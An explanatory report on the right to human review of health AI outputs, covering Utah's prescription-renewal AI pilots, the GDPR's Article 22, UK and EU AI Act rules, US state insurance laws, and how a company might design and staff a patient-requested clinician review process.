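The office rejected a rule that would have made access to a patient's health record, or a free video visit, a condition of renewal. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one or the other, and record why they decline. It also proposed stricter rules for certain drugs:

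- For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the AI would ask about bleeding before each renewal, and patients would need current lab results and regular physician visits.
- The AI could not renew short courses of steroids on its own.
- Patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug that can lower potassium, would need a recent blood test.
- Flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, would come off the list.

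By October, the state had removed flecainide and the headache drug butalbital. The memo doesn't propose a blood test for lisinopril, although the panel it proposes for chlorthalidone would reveal the man's high potassium.

The office also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". If the clause stayed, a patient might have trouble holding anyone responsible for a renewal that no physician had reviewed.

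### The October expansion and the pilots' current status

On October 5, 2026, Utah announced new health AI pilots and outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The state also signed agreements with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test tools and report back (Utah News Dispatch, 2026, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*). Three new pilots could eventually provide medicines or care plans without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). In these pilots, August AI will renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness will offer physical therapy, and Nolla Health will treat acne.

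Nolla's three-stage pilot goes beyond renewals by letting its AI issue a patient's first prescription (Lund, 2026, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*). The drugs are low-risk creams and gels. Hard stops exclude patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne.

The office's FAQ describes tighter checks for Nolla than for Doctronic. In the first stage, two independent Utah physicians must approve each prescription. To advance, the AI needs at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops over hundreds of cases. This standard is demanding if both physicians must agree with the AI for a case to count as agreement, since Doctronic's results suggest a rate of about 85% by that measure. In the last stage, physicians check at least 10% of cases each month.

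The FAQ also says that outside technical firms and academic groups will examine decision logs and test the safeguards. This outside review addresses the main weakness in Doctronic's early results, provided the evaluators choose their own cases and can see the full conversations.

Doctronic was still in phase one seven months into the program, according to Fierce Healthcare, so a physician was approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. Its agreement was due to end in October 2026. According to the office's FAQ as of October 24, the office would have to decide whether to extend it.

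Legion had not started by December 2, when it announced $17 million in new funding. *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company plans to launch by the end of the year, so nobody yet knows whether its AI can reach 98%.

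## When the law entitles a person to human review

Legion's agreement with Utah requires its AI to hand over any patient who asks for human review. Most users of health AI aren't covered by such an agreement and have to rely on general law. The main laws give people a right to human review of *decisions*, and a chatbot's answer may not count as a decision. If the AI tells the man with high potassium that his result is probably harmless, it may influence him, but it hasn't granted or refused him anything.

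### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known right of this kind is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It applies only if all three of these conditions hold:

- There is a decision about a person.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing.
- It has legal effects for the person, or affects them "similarly significantly".

A company may not make such a decision unless a contract with the person requires it, EU or national law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions based on health data also need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A health app would therefore usually ask for consent, and users who gave it would keep the right to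 human intervention.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, interpreted the three conditions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her credit score but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

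The CJEU disagreed. It held that the score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. Otherwise, the CJEU reasoned, there would be a gap in the borrower's protection, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the agency would have no duty to explain it. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

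A health company therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by calling its AI's output advice. If a clinic turned away nearly everyone whom an AI rated as low urgency, the rating would closely resemble SCHUFA's score. In an ordinary chat, however, the patient himself relies on the answer, and the ruling doesn't settle whether his reliance can turn advice into a decision about him.

### A symptom answer, a refused renewal and an insurance denial

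The table applies the three conditions to outputs that the man might receive in Europe.

| Output | Is it a decision? | Is it solely automated? | Is the effect significant? | Right to human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your potassium is probably nothing to worry about" | Doubtful, because he chooses what to do next | Yes | Possibly, if he delays care | Probably not |
| The AI refuses to renew his lisinopril | Yes | Yes, unless a clinician considers the case first | Yes, because he loses access to treatment | Probably |
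| His insurer's software refuses to pay for a potassium test | Yes | It depends on what the doctor who signs the denial does | Yes, because it affects his claim to payment | Yes, if nobody properly considers the case |

One can reasonably argue that the symptom answer should count. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, defines a decision broadly in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A decision can be any conclusion, reached after analysis, that may influence what someone does. The system has to evaluate personal information, so an interpretation of the man's own potassium result could qualify, while a general fact about lisinopril would not. The ICO also lists health among the areas where effects can be significant.

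But the ICO's health example is access to medical treatment, which a chat answer doesn't control, since the man can ignore it and call his doctor. If every influential sentence counted as a decision, even a tip about coffee might qualify. The argument is much stronger when the AI controls the next step, for example if an app won't offer him an appointment because it rates his symptoms as minor.

The refused renewal is an easier case. If a European version of Doctronic passed doubtful cases to a physician, a person would make any decision to refuse. But if its software couldn't read the man's pill label and offered him only a technical support email address, he would in practice be refused without anyone having considered his case.

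A wrong *approval* could also count as a significant decision, and it could be more dangerous. But the man would have little reason to contest a renewal he had asked for, so a right that depends on a complaint protects him poorly against a harmful approval.

The insurance denial has the clearest effect, because he may have a contractual right to the money. A doctor's signature could take the denial outside Article 22, but only if the doctor really made the decision. The 1.2 seconds per case in Cigna's records seems too short to meet that standard.

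### The UK's new rules

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has now rewritten this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on February 5, 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The regulator describes this as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

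For health products, the change is smaller than that sounds. A company that bases a significant automated decision on health data still needs one of three justifications:

- The person's explicit consent
- A contract, together with a substantial public interest
- A legal requirement or authorization, also with a substantial public interest

Every significant automated decision also needs four safeguards, which the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explains. The company must give the person information about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention, and contest it. The information has to cover what happened in that person's case, so a general privacy notice isn't enough.

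The ICO distinguishes *human involvement* from *human intervention*. Human involvement happens before a decision takes effect. If it is meaningful, the decision isn't solely automated and the safeguards don't apply. Human intervention is a review that the person affected requests after a solely automated decision. In both cases, the human reviewer needs suitable training, the relevant data, and the authority to change the result.

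Meaningful involvement requires a person to take part in each decision. Spot checks don't count because they miss some decisions, and helping to design the system doesn't count either. If Utah's pilots were in the UK, the physician's approval in phase one would probably qualify. The retrospective review in phase two would come too late, and the monthly sample in phase three would miss most cases. Patients would gain a legal right to human review when the company stopped having a physician approve each renewal in advance.

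That arrangement is sensible, but it rewards companies for nominal human involvement. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, written about recruitment, says that employers may choose between real involvement in each decision and automation with safeguards. A health company has the same choice. If it employs a physician who approves everything at a glance, it may claim that its patients have no right to further review. The requirement that involvement be "meaningful" should prevent this, but a patient can't see how long the physician spent on the case. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organizations apply the standard inconsistently.

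The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code of practice, so this guidance could still change. The draft gives companies up to one month to act on a request, and two more months if the request is complex, which is far too long for urgent requests, such as one from a man whose tablets run out tonight.

The EU is considering a looser Article 22 as well. The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the European Commission's proposal would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that EU governments appeared to have dropped that change. Their later draft, from May (Council of the EU, 2026), has a narrower provision, under which a company may automate a decision that a contract requires even if a human could have made it. According to White's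 *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the governments agreed their negotiating position in October, but the European Parliament hadn't yet agreed its own. Until they reach a deal, the existing Article 22 applies.

### The EU AI Act: oversight and explanation

The GDPR regulates what a company does with a person's data, while the EU's AI Act regulates the AI system itself. Article 14 of the Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The oversight has to suit the risk, so Article 14 doesn't require someone to approve each output. It also doesn't give a person the right to have someone review their case.

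Article 86 gives people the right to ask for an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems has a legal or similarly significant effect on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization that used the system must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers only systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, but most medical devices count as high-risk through a separate list of regulated products.

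| Health product | Article 14 (oversight) | Article 86 (explanation) | High-risk rules start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic software that needs an outside safety assessment as a medical device | Yes | No, unless its use is also in Annex III | August 2, 2028 |
| Emergency patient triage | Yes | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Risk assessment and pricing for health insurance | Yes | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
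| A public authority's assessment of who can get healthcare services | Yes | Yes | December 2, 2027 |
| A general chatbot that its maker doesn't intend for medical use | Probably not | No | None |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, postponed some of the original Act's rules. EU governments gave it final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it depends on them to define a high-risk system, so people probably can't make much use of it before December 2027.

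Ankolekar overstates what Article 86 of the AI Act provides for an ordinary diagnostic device by describing the Act as a legal basis for patients to ask about AI systems that influence their care. For health insurance, Annex III lists software that prices a policy but not software that rejects a claim under one.

A company can fully explain a decision without anyone reviewing whether it was right. An insurer can tell the man exactly why its software refused to pay for his potassium test, perhaps because his diagnosis code wasn't on a list, and still refuse to pay. In 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach a result, and that a complex formula isn't enough. That ruling helps someone work out what to challenge.

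Medical AI's conclusions are also hard to explain. Ankolekar describes a radiologist whose software rates a lung nodule as 87% likely to be cancer and highlights part of the scan. She can tell her patient what the AI concluded, but not why. Ankolekar suggests that patients need to know what the system recommends, how confident it is, where it is known to perform poorly, and what else they could do. The man could use that information to decide whether to ask for a review, but someone would still have to do the review.

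### The United States

The US has no general federal AI law, as EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) points out. HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, controls how healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors use patient information, but it doesn't entitle anyone to human review of an AI's answer. The FDA's device rules govern whether a company may sell a product. Most of the relevant rights therefore come from state law.

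State protection is strongest for insurance denials. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. The software must also use the patient's own medical history, not only data about groups. Since mid-2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, using independent judgment.

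Patients don't have to ask for this protection, which makes it stronger than a right to review on request. But California's law specifies only who must decide, not how carefully. Many states already required a doctor's review when Cigna's doctors were signing denials in batches. Arizona's wording addresses this problem more directly, though a regulator would still need records of how reviews were done. Under federal law, patients in most health plans can also appeal a medical denial and then take it to an independent outside reviewer. An outside review finally got Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test paid for.

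Some states also regulate automated decisions outside insurance. From January 1, 2027, California's privacy regulations will apply to companies already using technology to replace or substantially replace human judgment in decisions that include whether to provide or deny healthcare services. People will be able to opt out unless the company lets them appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. This rule might help the man if an AI service refused to renew his prescription. But California's privacy law exempts a lot of medical information that other health-privacy laws cover, so the most clinical products may fall outside it.

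Colorado's 2024 AI law similarly provided for appeals against harmful decisions in areas including healthcare and insurance, with human review where technically feasible. Lawmakers postponed its start to June 30, 2026 and then began rewriting it, so anyone relying on this right will need to check which version is in force.

Another California law, AB 3030, is closer to covering chatbot answers. If a clinic, hospital or physician's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their health, it must tell them so and explain how to reach a human. Neither is required if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The law entitles patients to instructions for reaching a human, but not to human review of the message, and it doesn't cover a technology company that offers a chatbot directly to the public.

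### What these laws leave uncovered

Suppose the man lives in California, asks a general chatbot about his potassium, and reads that he can wait until his next appointment. None of these laws clearly entitles him to have a clinician check that answer, because no insurer has denied him care, no clinic sent the message, and he hasn't been refused a service. He could sue, as Scott Winters has done, but only after the answer had harmed him.

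He would be only slightly better off in Europe. Article 22 probably doesn't cover the answer, and the AI Act's oversight duty won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Even then, a company may argue that its chatbot isn't a medical device because it isn't intended for diagnosis.

As a result, the law protects people best when an AI refuses them something. That makes sense for loans and insurance, where refusal is the usual harm. A health chatbot can do more harm by reassuring someone who needs care, and that person is then unlikely to ask for a review.

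### A general right to a human decision

A broader right to a human decision could fill some of these gaps. *The right to human decision*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that governments with authority over most of the world's population have endorsed this right in some form. Many of these endorsements are in ethics guidelines, which people may not be able to enforce. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* discusses it as a possible new human right, but notes that moving from digital rights to human rights is controversial. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) found that no jurisdiction had defined the right precisely.

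The ICML paper distinguishes three proposals: letting people contest an AI's decision before a human reviewer, letting them opt out and have a human decide from the start, and excluding machines from certain kinds of decision. A free chatbot with hundreds of millions of users couldn't offer everyone a physician instead, so a right to opt out might end the service. Excluding machines is more practical for a narrow class of decisions. SB 1120 does this in a limited way, by stopping software from denying care but not from approving it.

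The best argument for a right to contest an automated decision is that the man may know something the AI doesn't. If the AI never asked about palpitations, he can tell the reviewer about them. *Human Review of Automated Decision* argues for review on request whenever an automated decision draws on data about a person's mental health. It treats review as a remedy after the fact and warns that offering review doesn't justify using the system.

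Critics reply that human decisions can be worse than automated ones. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), Huq found every possible justification for a right to a human decision wanting. He would instead give people a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist on humans most firmly where the stakes are highest, including in healthcare, despite significant evidence that automation works well there. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues similarly warn about physicians who "correct" a more accurate AI.

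These objections are strong against requiring a human for every decision, but weaker against a right to contest. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reviewer corrects 70% of wrong outputs and spoils 5% of right ones. If 1% of outputs are wrong, reviewing 10,000 of them would correct 70 and spoil 495, leaving 425 more errors than before. If people mostly ask for a review when something seems wrong, so that 20% of contested outputs really are wrong, reviewing 1,000 of those would correct 140 and spoil 40, leaving 100 fewer errors. The benefit depends on whether users' doubts are a useful sign of error, which a company could measure from its own review requests.

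A right to a better decision also requires a way to detect when a particular decision was bad. A second AI could sometimes do this, and faster than a person. But it may make the same mistakes as the first, and it may be unable to obtain a missing blood test or examine the patient.

A right to contest a decision can't replace a company's own audits, because someone who is very ill may not have the energy to ask for a review.

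The ICML paper also warns that it is not always clear whether a human made a decision, and that people working with AI will make this harder to tell. A physician reviewing the man's complaint might ask a language model for a second opinion and adopt it. Banning that would sometimes make the review worse. It would be more useful to require, as the ICO's draft does, that the reviewer consider the original facts and the man's new evidence and have the power to change the result.

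## Handling a request for human review from start to finish

A company can promise its users a human review even where no law requires one. Under Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, patients can ask for a physician's review at any point in a renewal. Doctronic must show this option clearly throughout the interface, so patients can reach ordinary care "without barriers". From phase two, it must also track the *patient escalation rate*, the share of renewals in which the patient asks for a human.

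Legion Health's patients may ask for human review at any time, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reports that urgent reviews should reach a provider's queue within 24 business hours. This deadline is weak for urgent requests because, if a business day has eight hours, a request made on Friday evening could enter the queue as late as Wednesday afternoon. If the clock skips only weekends, the request could enter the queue as late as Monday evening. In either case, the patient would still have to wait for someone to open the case.

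These clauses leave most of the process for the company to design. Suppose the man with high potassium lives in Utah, and an AI has renewed his lisinopril for 90 days in a later phase, when no physician approves renewals first. At seven on Friday evening he opens his clinic's website, sees a potassium result of 5.8 mmol/L, and wonders whether the AI should have renewed the drug.

### Making the request

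A user may not doubt the AI's output until days after the chat, so the option to request human review should appear beside every output, in saved conversations, and in the message confirming a prescription renewal. Doctronic's clause covers any point "in the renewal process", and a company could argue that the process ended when the prescription reached the pharmacy. The option should also appear on screens where the AI refuses a request or can't read a pill label, because those users have the most obvious reason to want a person's help.

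A request can easily go to the wrong place. Many chatbots have a thumbs-down button, and a worried user may think that pressing it alerts someone. Before its AI discusses a patient's renewal, Doctronic has to tell the patient how to complain to the state. A complaint may lead the state to investigate, but it doesn't connect the patient with a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has received customer support questions unrelated to safety and passed them to Doctronic. The screen should therefore tell users which route leads to a clinician and how soon.

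The form should ask the man what worries him, whether he has symptoms now, and whether he has already acted on the output. It should accept "I don't know, it just seems wrong" as an answer to the first question, since he can't be expected to find the AI's mistake. It should also let him attach the potassium result.

People may give up on requesting a human review if the form is long or a chatbot tries to talk them out of it. An AI explanation can sometimes clear up a simple misunderstanding, but the request should enter the queue before the AI offers one. The company should also count the requests that people start and abandon, because otherwise a badly designed form would make the escalation rate look misleadingly low.

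### Checking urgency and freezing the action

Software should check the request for signs of an emergency as soon as the man submits it. If he reports a fluttering heart or new muscle weakness, he should see emergency instructions at once, without waiting for a review. If he has no symptoms, a potassium of 5.8 might have a one-hour limit for review. Doctronic's agreement promises "immediate physician attention" for urgent cases but doesn't define "immediate" in minutes.

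The user's condition may change while he waits. The confirmation message should give the expected wait, list the symptoms that need emergency care, and let him add to the request. The system should recheck urgency after each addition, because otherwise he could stay in the one-hour queue after writing that he feels faint.

Next, the product freezes any action that hasn't taken effect. A draft still behind the release gate stays there. If the prescription has reached the pharmacy, someone asks the pharmacist not to hand over the tablets. The AI's earlier answer can't be recalled, but the product can mark it as under review and stop sending reminders based on it, such as "Time to take your lisinopril."

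Freezing a renewal can also be dangerous. Someone with one tablet left of a drug that prevents blood clots may be safer if the renewal goes ahead while a physician reviews it. Patients would also learn not to ask for review if every request froze their renewal. Clinicians should decide in advance, for each group of drugs, whether a request stops the renewal or lets it continue. A few days' supply could cover the wait, but a physician or pharmacist would have to arrange it, because Doctronic's AI can't authorize one that small.

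### Building the case file and finding a reviewer

The case file should contain the usual record of the output and the data behind it, along with the man's reasons for requesting review and anything that has happened since. Doctronic has to log every decision point and keep the log available for review, but the agreement also exempts its AI from the usual telehealth duty to create, keep and provide patients' medical records. The man therefore has no guarantee of seeing the record a reviewer would use to judge his case, and may be unable to correct it.

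A complete log can still lack the most important fact. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who found nothing in public materials to show that Doctronic's AI can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. They concluded, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that someone reviewing a renewal may also lack discharge summaries and allergy documentation.

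The file should list what is missing, for example "No kidney test available", because a reviewer can easily overlook an empty field. In this case, the man has supplied the missing potassium result himself.

The reviewer generally needs a license in the state where the patient is at the time, which may not be where he lives. If the man has gone to Nevada for the weekend, a Utah license may not be enough. Doctronic checks a patient's location before each renewal, and Legion's program covers only residents who are physically in Utah. But a request for review can come days later from somewhere else, so the software should check the location again.

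Doctronic told the state that it had more than 100 physicians in Utah, so it should usually be able to find one with the right license. The reviewer also needs the authority to change a prescription and should have had no part in the original decision. In a common failure, the request goes to whoever is available, that person can only pass it on, and the man has to explain everything twice.

### Reaching a decision and explaining it

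The physician should consider the man's concern and the lab result and form a view before reading the AI's reasons for renewing. Here, the physician phones him and learns that he recently started using a potassium-based salt substitute. The AI had asked about his medicines and supplements, but he didn't think of salt as either.

A reviewer can uphold an output, change it or withdraw it. In this case, the physician could shorten the 90-day renewal to 30 days and require a blood test first, but instead withdraws it and tells the man to stop taking lisinopril until he has repeated the test the next morning. The software should also let a reviewer mark a case as undecided until more information arrives. Otherwise, a busy reviewer may uphold the output because that takes the least work.

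Reviewers will also disagree. Fierce Healthcare reported that in Utah's pilot, when one physician wanted more information before a renewal, a second physician usually thought it unnecessary. A reviewer's change to the AI's output therefore doesn't prove that the AI was wrong, and a patient who could keep asking for new reviewers might eventually get the answer he wanted. The company could allow one further review by a physician who hasn't seen the first decision, and more only if the patient has new information. If the two physicians disagree, a senior clinician should decide.

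The reply should tell the man what the physician decided, why, and what to do next. It might read: "I have withdrawn your renewal because your potassium was 5.8 and lisinopril can raise it. Please stop the tablets and the salt substitute, and repeat the blood test tomorrow morning." It should also give the physician's name, list the records they used, and explain how to challenge the decision. If the reply said only "We reviewed your case and stand by our answer", he couldn't tell whether anyone had noticed the potassium result.

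The physician should deliver urgent replies by phone. If the call goes to voicemail, the case should stay open and someone should try again, because a user who is emailed on Friday night to stop a medicine may not read the message before taking Saturday's tablet.

### Undoing the effect and correcting the AI

After a renewal is withdrawn in the company's software, the man may still have the tablets or be able to collect them. US prescribing systems can send a pharmacy an electronic cancellation, but pharmacies don't always process these reliably, so calling the pharmacy is safer. If he has already collected the tablets, the physician has to make sure he knows not to take them. His regular doctor also needs to know about the withdrawal, or the clinic may renew the same drug next week. The company should close the case only after someone has confirmed these steps.

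The company then has to find out why the error happened. The AI may have reasoned badly, lacked the lab result, or followed a rule that didn't require one. Retraining the model would fix only the first problem. In this case, the company might require a recent potassium result before renewing lisinopril and add a question about salt substitutes. It should also search for other patients whose renewals had the same gap and contact them, so that one request could protect many people who didn't suspect a problem.

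Doctronic's agreement describes using feedback on clinical outcomes to train the AI. Yet in *Prescription refills without the wait*, the company promises that it never uses patients' information to train AI models. These statements can both be true if the company changes its rules or creates fictional test cases from what it learns, but patients would benefit from a clearer explanation. The privacy promise also shouldn't stop the company from checking whether the corrected system still makes the same mistake.

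Doctronic's monthly reports to the state must include complaints and how often physicians agreed with the AI in escalated cases. It would help to list patient requests separately, with the share that changed the output and the time to a reply. An escalation rate of 1% could mean that patients are satisfied, can't find the button to request a review, or have learned that asking doesn't help.

### Sending a heart recording to a clinician

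Consumer heart monitors have offered a simpler form of review on request for years. AliveCor, a US company, sells devices that record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, when the user touches the electrodes for 30 seconds. Software labels the recording, for example as normal or possible atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The user can then pay to have a clinician read it. The price has varied but is well below that of a cardiology visit, and the reply normally takes about a day. AliveCor's subscription has also included periodic reviews by a cardiologist.

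This design works well because the clinician can read the original tracing instead of relying on the software's interpretation. The question is narrow, the evidence fits on a page, and the user gets a written reading. A chatbot's answer is harder to review because it may depend on a long conversation, several medicines and a lab result from another clinic.

Even a clinician can't rule out a heart attack from a 30-second tracing recorded at one or two points on the body. High potassium can change an ECG, but a normal-looking tracing doesn't prove that the level is safe, so the man shouldn't spend a day waiting for a reading. Selling reviews also creates an awkward incentive, because the company earns money when its software gives an unclear result and a worried user pays for an explanation.

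### How many reviewers the service needs

Suppose a product gives 60,000 outputs a day and users request human review of 1% of them, or 600. At six minutes each, these requests take 60 hours to review. If physicians spend 75% of their paid time on cases, the company has to pay for 80 hours a day, or ten eight-hour shifts. Reviewing every output would take 8,000 paid hours, or 1,000 shifts.

At a hypothetical wage of $150 an hour, 80 hours of review a day would cost $12,000. That is $20 per request, or 20 cents per output when averaged over all outputs. Reviewing every output would cost $1.2 million a day.

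The company also needs to know how many cases will be open at once. *Little's law*, a basic result in the study of queues, gives the answer for any service that keeps up with its work:

average number open = arrival rate × average time open.

The 600 requests arrive at an average of 25 an hour. If each takes two hours from request to reply, 25 × 2 = 50 are open at any time. By the same calculation, at six minutes (0.1 hours) per review, reviewers are working on only 25 × 0.1 = 2.5 cases at a time, and the other 47 or so are waiting. Reading faster would therefore barely shorten the two hours.

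If any reviewer could handle any request, nobody would need to wait that long. The table shows waits calculated with a standard queueing formula, assuming that requests arrive at random at this rate and reviewers work without breaks.

| Reviewers on duty | Share of time they are busy | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63% | About 1 minute |
| 3 | 83% | About 8 minutes |
| 2 | 100% | Keeps growing, by 5 requests an hour |

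If one of four reviewers is ill, patients would hardly notice, but with two ill the service can't keep up with requests. A company therefore needs people on call as well as enough reviewers for an average day.

Reviewers need a license in the patient's state, so not every reviewer can take every request. About 1% of Americans live in Utah, so a national product with 600 requests a day might get six from there. Those six would take 36 minutes in total but could come at any hour, and no company would employ a Utah physician around the clock for that alone. It could use physicians licensed in many states, or share staff with a video-visit service, as Doctronic is well placed to do. Delays also occur when a reviewer waits for a lab to send records or for a patient to answer the phone.

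Night shifts make coverage more expensive. Suppose five requests an hour arrive during eight night hours and 35 an hour during the rest of the day. One reviewer could handle the night requests in half their time, but the company needs two in case one is ill or on a long call. It needs five during the day. The total is 96 paid hours a day instead of 80, and the company pays for the extra 16 so that reviewers are available when few requests arrive.

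A short surge in requests can cause delays that last much longer than the surge itself. If a software update produces alarming lab explanations, daytime requests might triple from 35 to 105 an hour for two hours. Five reviewers can handle at most 50 an hour, so 110 requests pile up. Once the surge ends, the reviewers can handle only 15 extra cases an hour and need more than seven hours to clear the backlog. Doubling the staff when the surge ends would clear it in less than two hours.

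Many requests in such a surge will concern the same fault. A senior clinician can write one correction for everyone affected while reviewers handle the urgent and unusual cases. The company should also switch off the faulty feature. If it can't bring in more reviewers, it should tell users the real waiting time and direct urgent cases elsewhere, even though this makes the product look less impressive.

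An average wait can hide the patients who wait longest. A service could answer 590 people in ten minutes each, leave another ten waiting all weekend, and still report an average of under an hour. Managers should also track the oldest open request and the number of requests past their deadline.

### Who asks and who doesn't

The main weakness of review on request is that people ask only when they suspect a mistake. Suppose again that 1% of all outputs are wrong, or 600 a day, and that 20% of the outputs people query are wrong. Reviewers then see 120 of these errors, and the other 480 reach people who never ask for a review. If reviewers correct 70% of the errors they see, they fix 84 a day, or 14% of the total.

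Requests are still a good place to look for errors. A reviewer would find an error in one of every five requests, but in only one of every hundred randomly chosen outputs. But requests contain the errors users can notice. A patient may spot a wrong drug name but believe a calm explanation of a dangerous lab result. Random audits find fewer errors per hour, but they can find the kinds that nobody suspects.

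Nonalgorithmic reports data on Utah's pilot from an investigation by the radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. Doctronic received 2,317 renewal requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both physicians disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. Physicians found these problems by checking the AI's approvals, without waiting for patients to question them.

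The pilot's size also makes its patient escalation rate hard to interpret. If 1% of those patients had asked for a physician, there would have been about 23 requests in nine months, too few to compare drugs or to tell whether Spanish speakers ask less often than English speakers.

Health insurance provides much larger numbers. KFF, a US health-policy research organization, examined 2023 data on plans sold through HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. Customers appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, and insurers reversed about 44% of those denials on appeal. In Medicare Advantage, private insurance mainly for people over 65, insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care that year. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and about 82% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

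About one Medicare Advantage refusal in ten was reversed on appeal, and nobody re-examined most of the rest. Many people therefore accept a decision that a review might have changed. The 82% success rate for appeals can't be applied to all refusals, because people and their doctors probably appeal when they have a strong case. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor sends a missing document, so the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available.

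The request rate for health chatbots could be higher or lower than the appeal rate for insurers. Pressing a button is easier than writing an appeal, so people may ask more often about minor doubts. But patients learn from a denial letter that a decision has gone against them and how to challenge it, while a wrong but reassuring chatbot answer gives users no warning that anything is wrong. Doctors also help with insurance appeals, and a chatbot user may have no doctor who knows about the answer. The insurance data therefore support the general point that few people ask for review, but a company shouldn't use them to predict its own rate.

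A company can reach some of the people who don't request a review. It could message the man the next day to ask whether he has had palpitations or weakness, which is more useful than asking whether he was satisfied. Auditors could also review a random sample of answers given to groups that rarely request reviews, such as older users or people writing in a second language. If those answers contain as many errors as everyone else's, the low request rate reflects a problem with access rather than better answers.

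### Fees, language and access

Doctronic charges $4 for an AI renewal and $39 for a video visit. It gives no separate price for a review that a patient requests during a renewal. If the patient has to book a video visit to get one, the review could cost almost ten times as much as the renewal. That would be hard to reconcile with access "without barriers".

A company could reasonably worry that people would ask the AI a question only to request a free review and get a physician's opinion without paying $39. The company can limit a free review to whether the original output was right and safe, and charge for unrelated new questions. In the example above, spreading the cost of reviews over all outputs would add 20 cents to each. That is a lot of money for a free chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but a service that charges $4 for a renewal could probably afford it. Charging for reviews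 and refunding the fee only when the reviewer finds an error would still discourage people who can't afford to pay upfront.

Language can also prevent a fair review. Utah's AI office has heard anecdotal praise for Doctronic's multilingual support, but if the AI chats with a patient in Spanish, the reviewer must be able to read Spanish too. An English translation may hide the original problem. For example, *mareado* can mean dizzy or nauseated, and the difference matters for a man with a possible heart problem. The reviewer should see both the original and the translation, and use a professional interpreter for the call if necessary.

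Online access is another barrier. Drug Topics (2026) points out that Doctronic relies on the internet and photographs of labels, which may exclude patients who use little technology, and that some people learn only at the pharmacy that their prescription has lapsed. A phone line would let these patients request a review, and a pharmacist could start one for them. Relatives who manage someone's medicines should also be able to request a review if they have the patient's permission or legal authority.

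If the man uses the product anonymously and gives no phone number or email address, nobody can send him a correction after he closes the browser. The product could ask for contact details when he requests a review and use them only for that case. If he declines, it should tell him before he leaves that he will have to return for the answer, and that he should call a clinician if the question can't wait.
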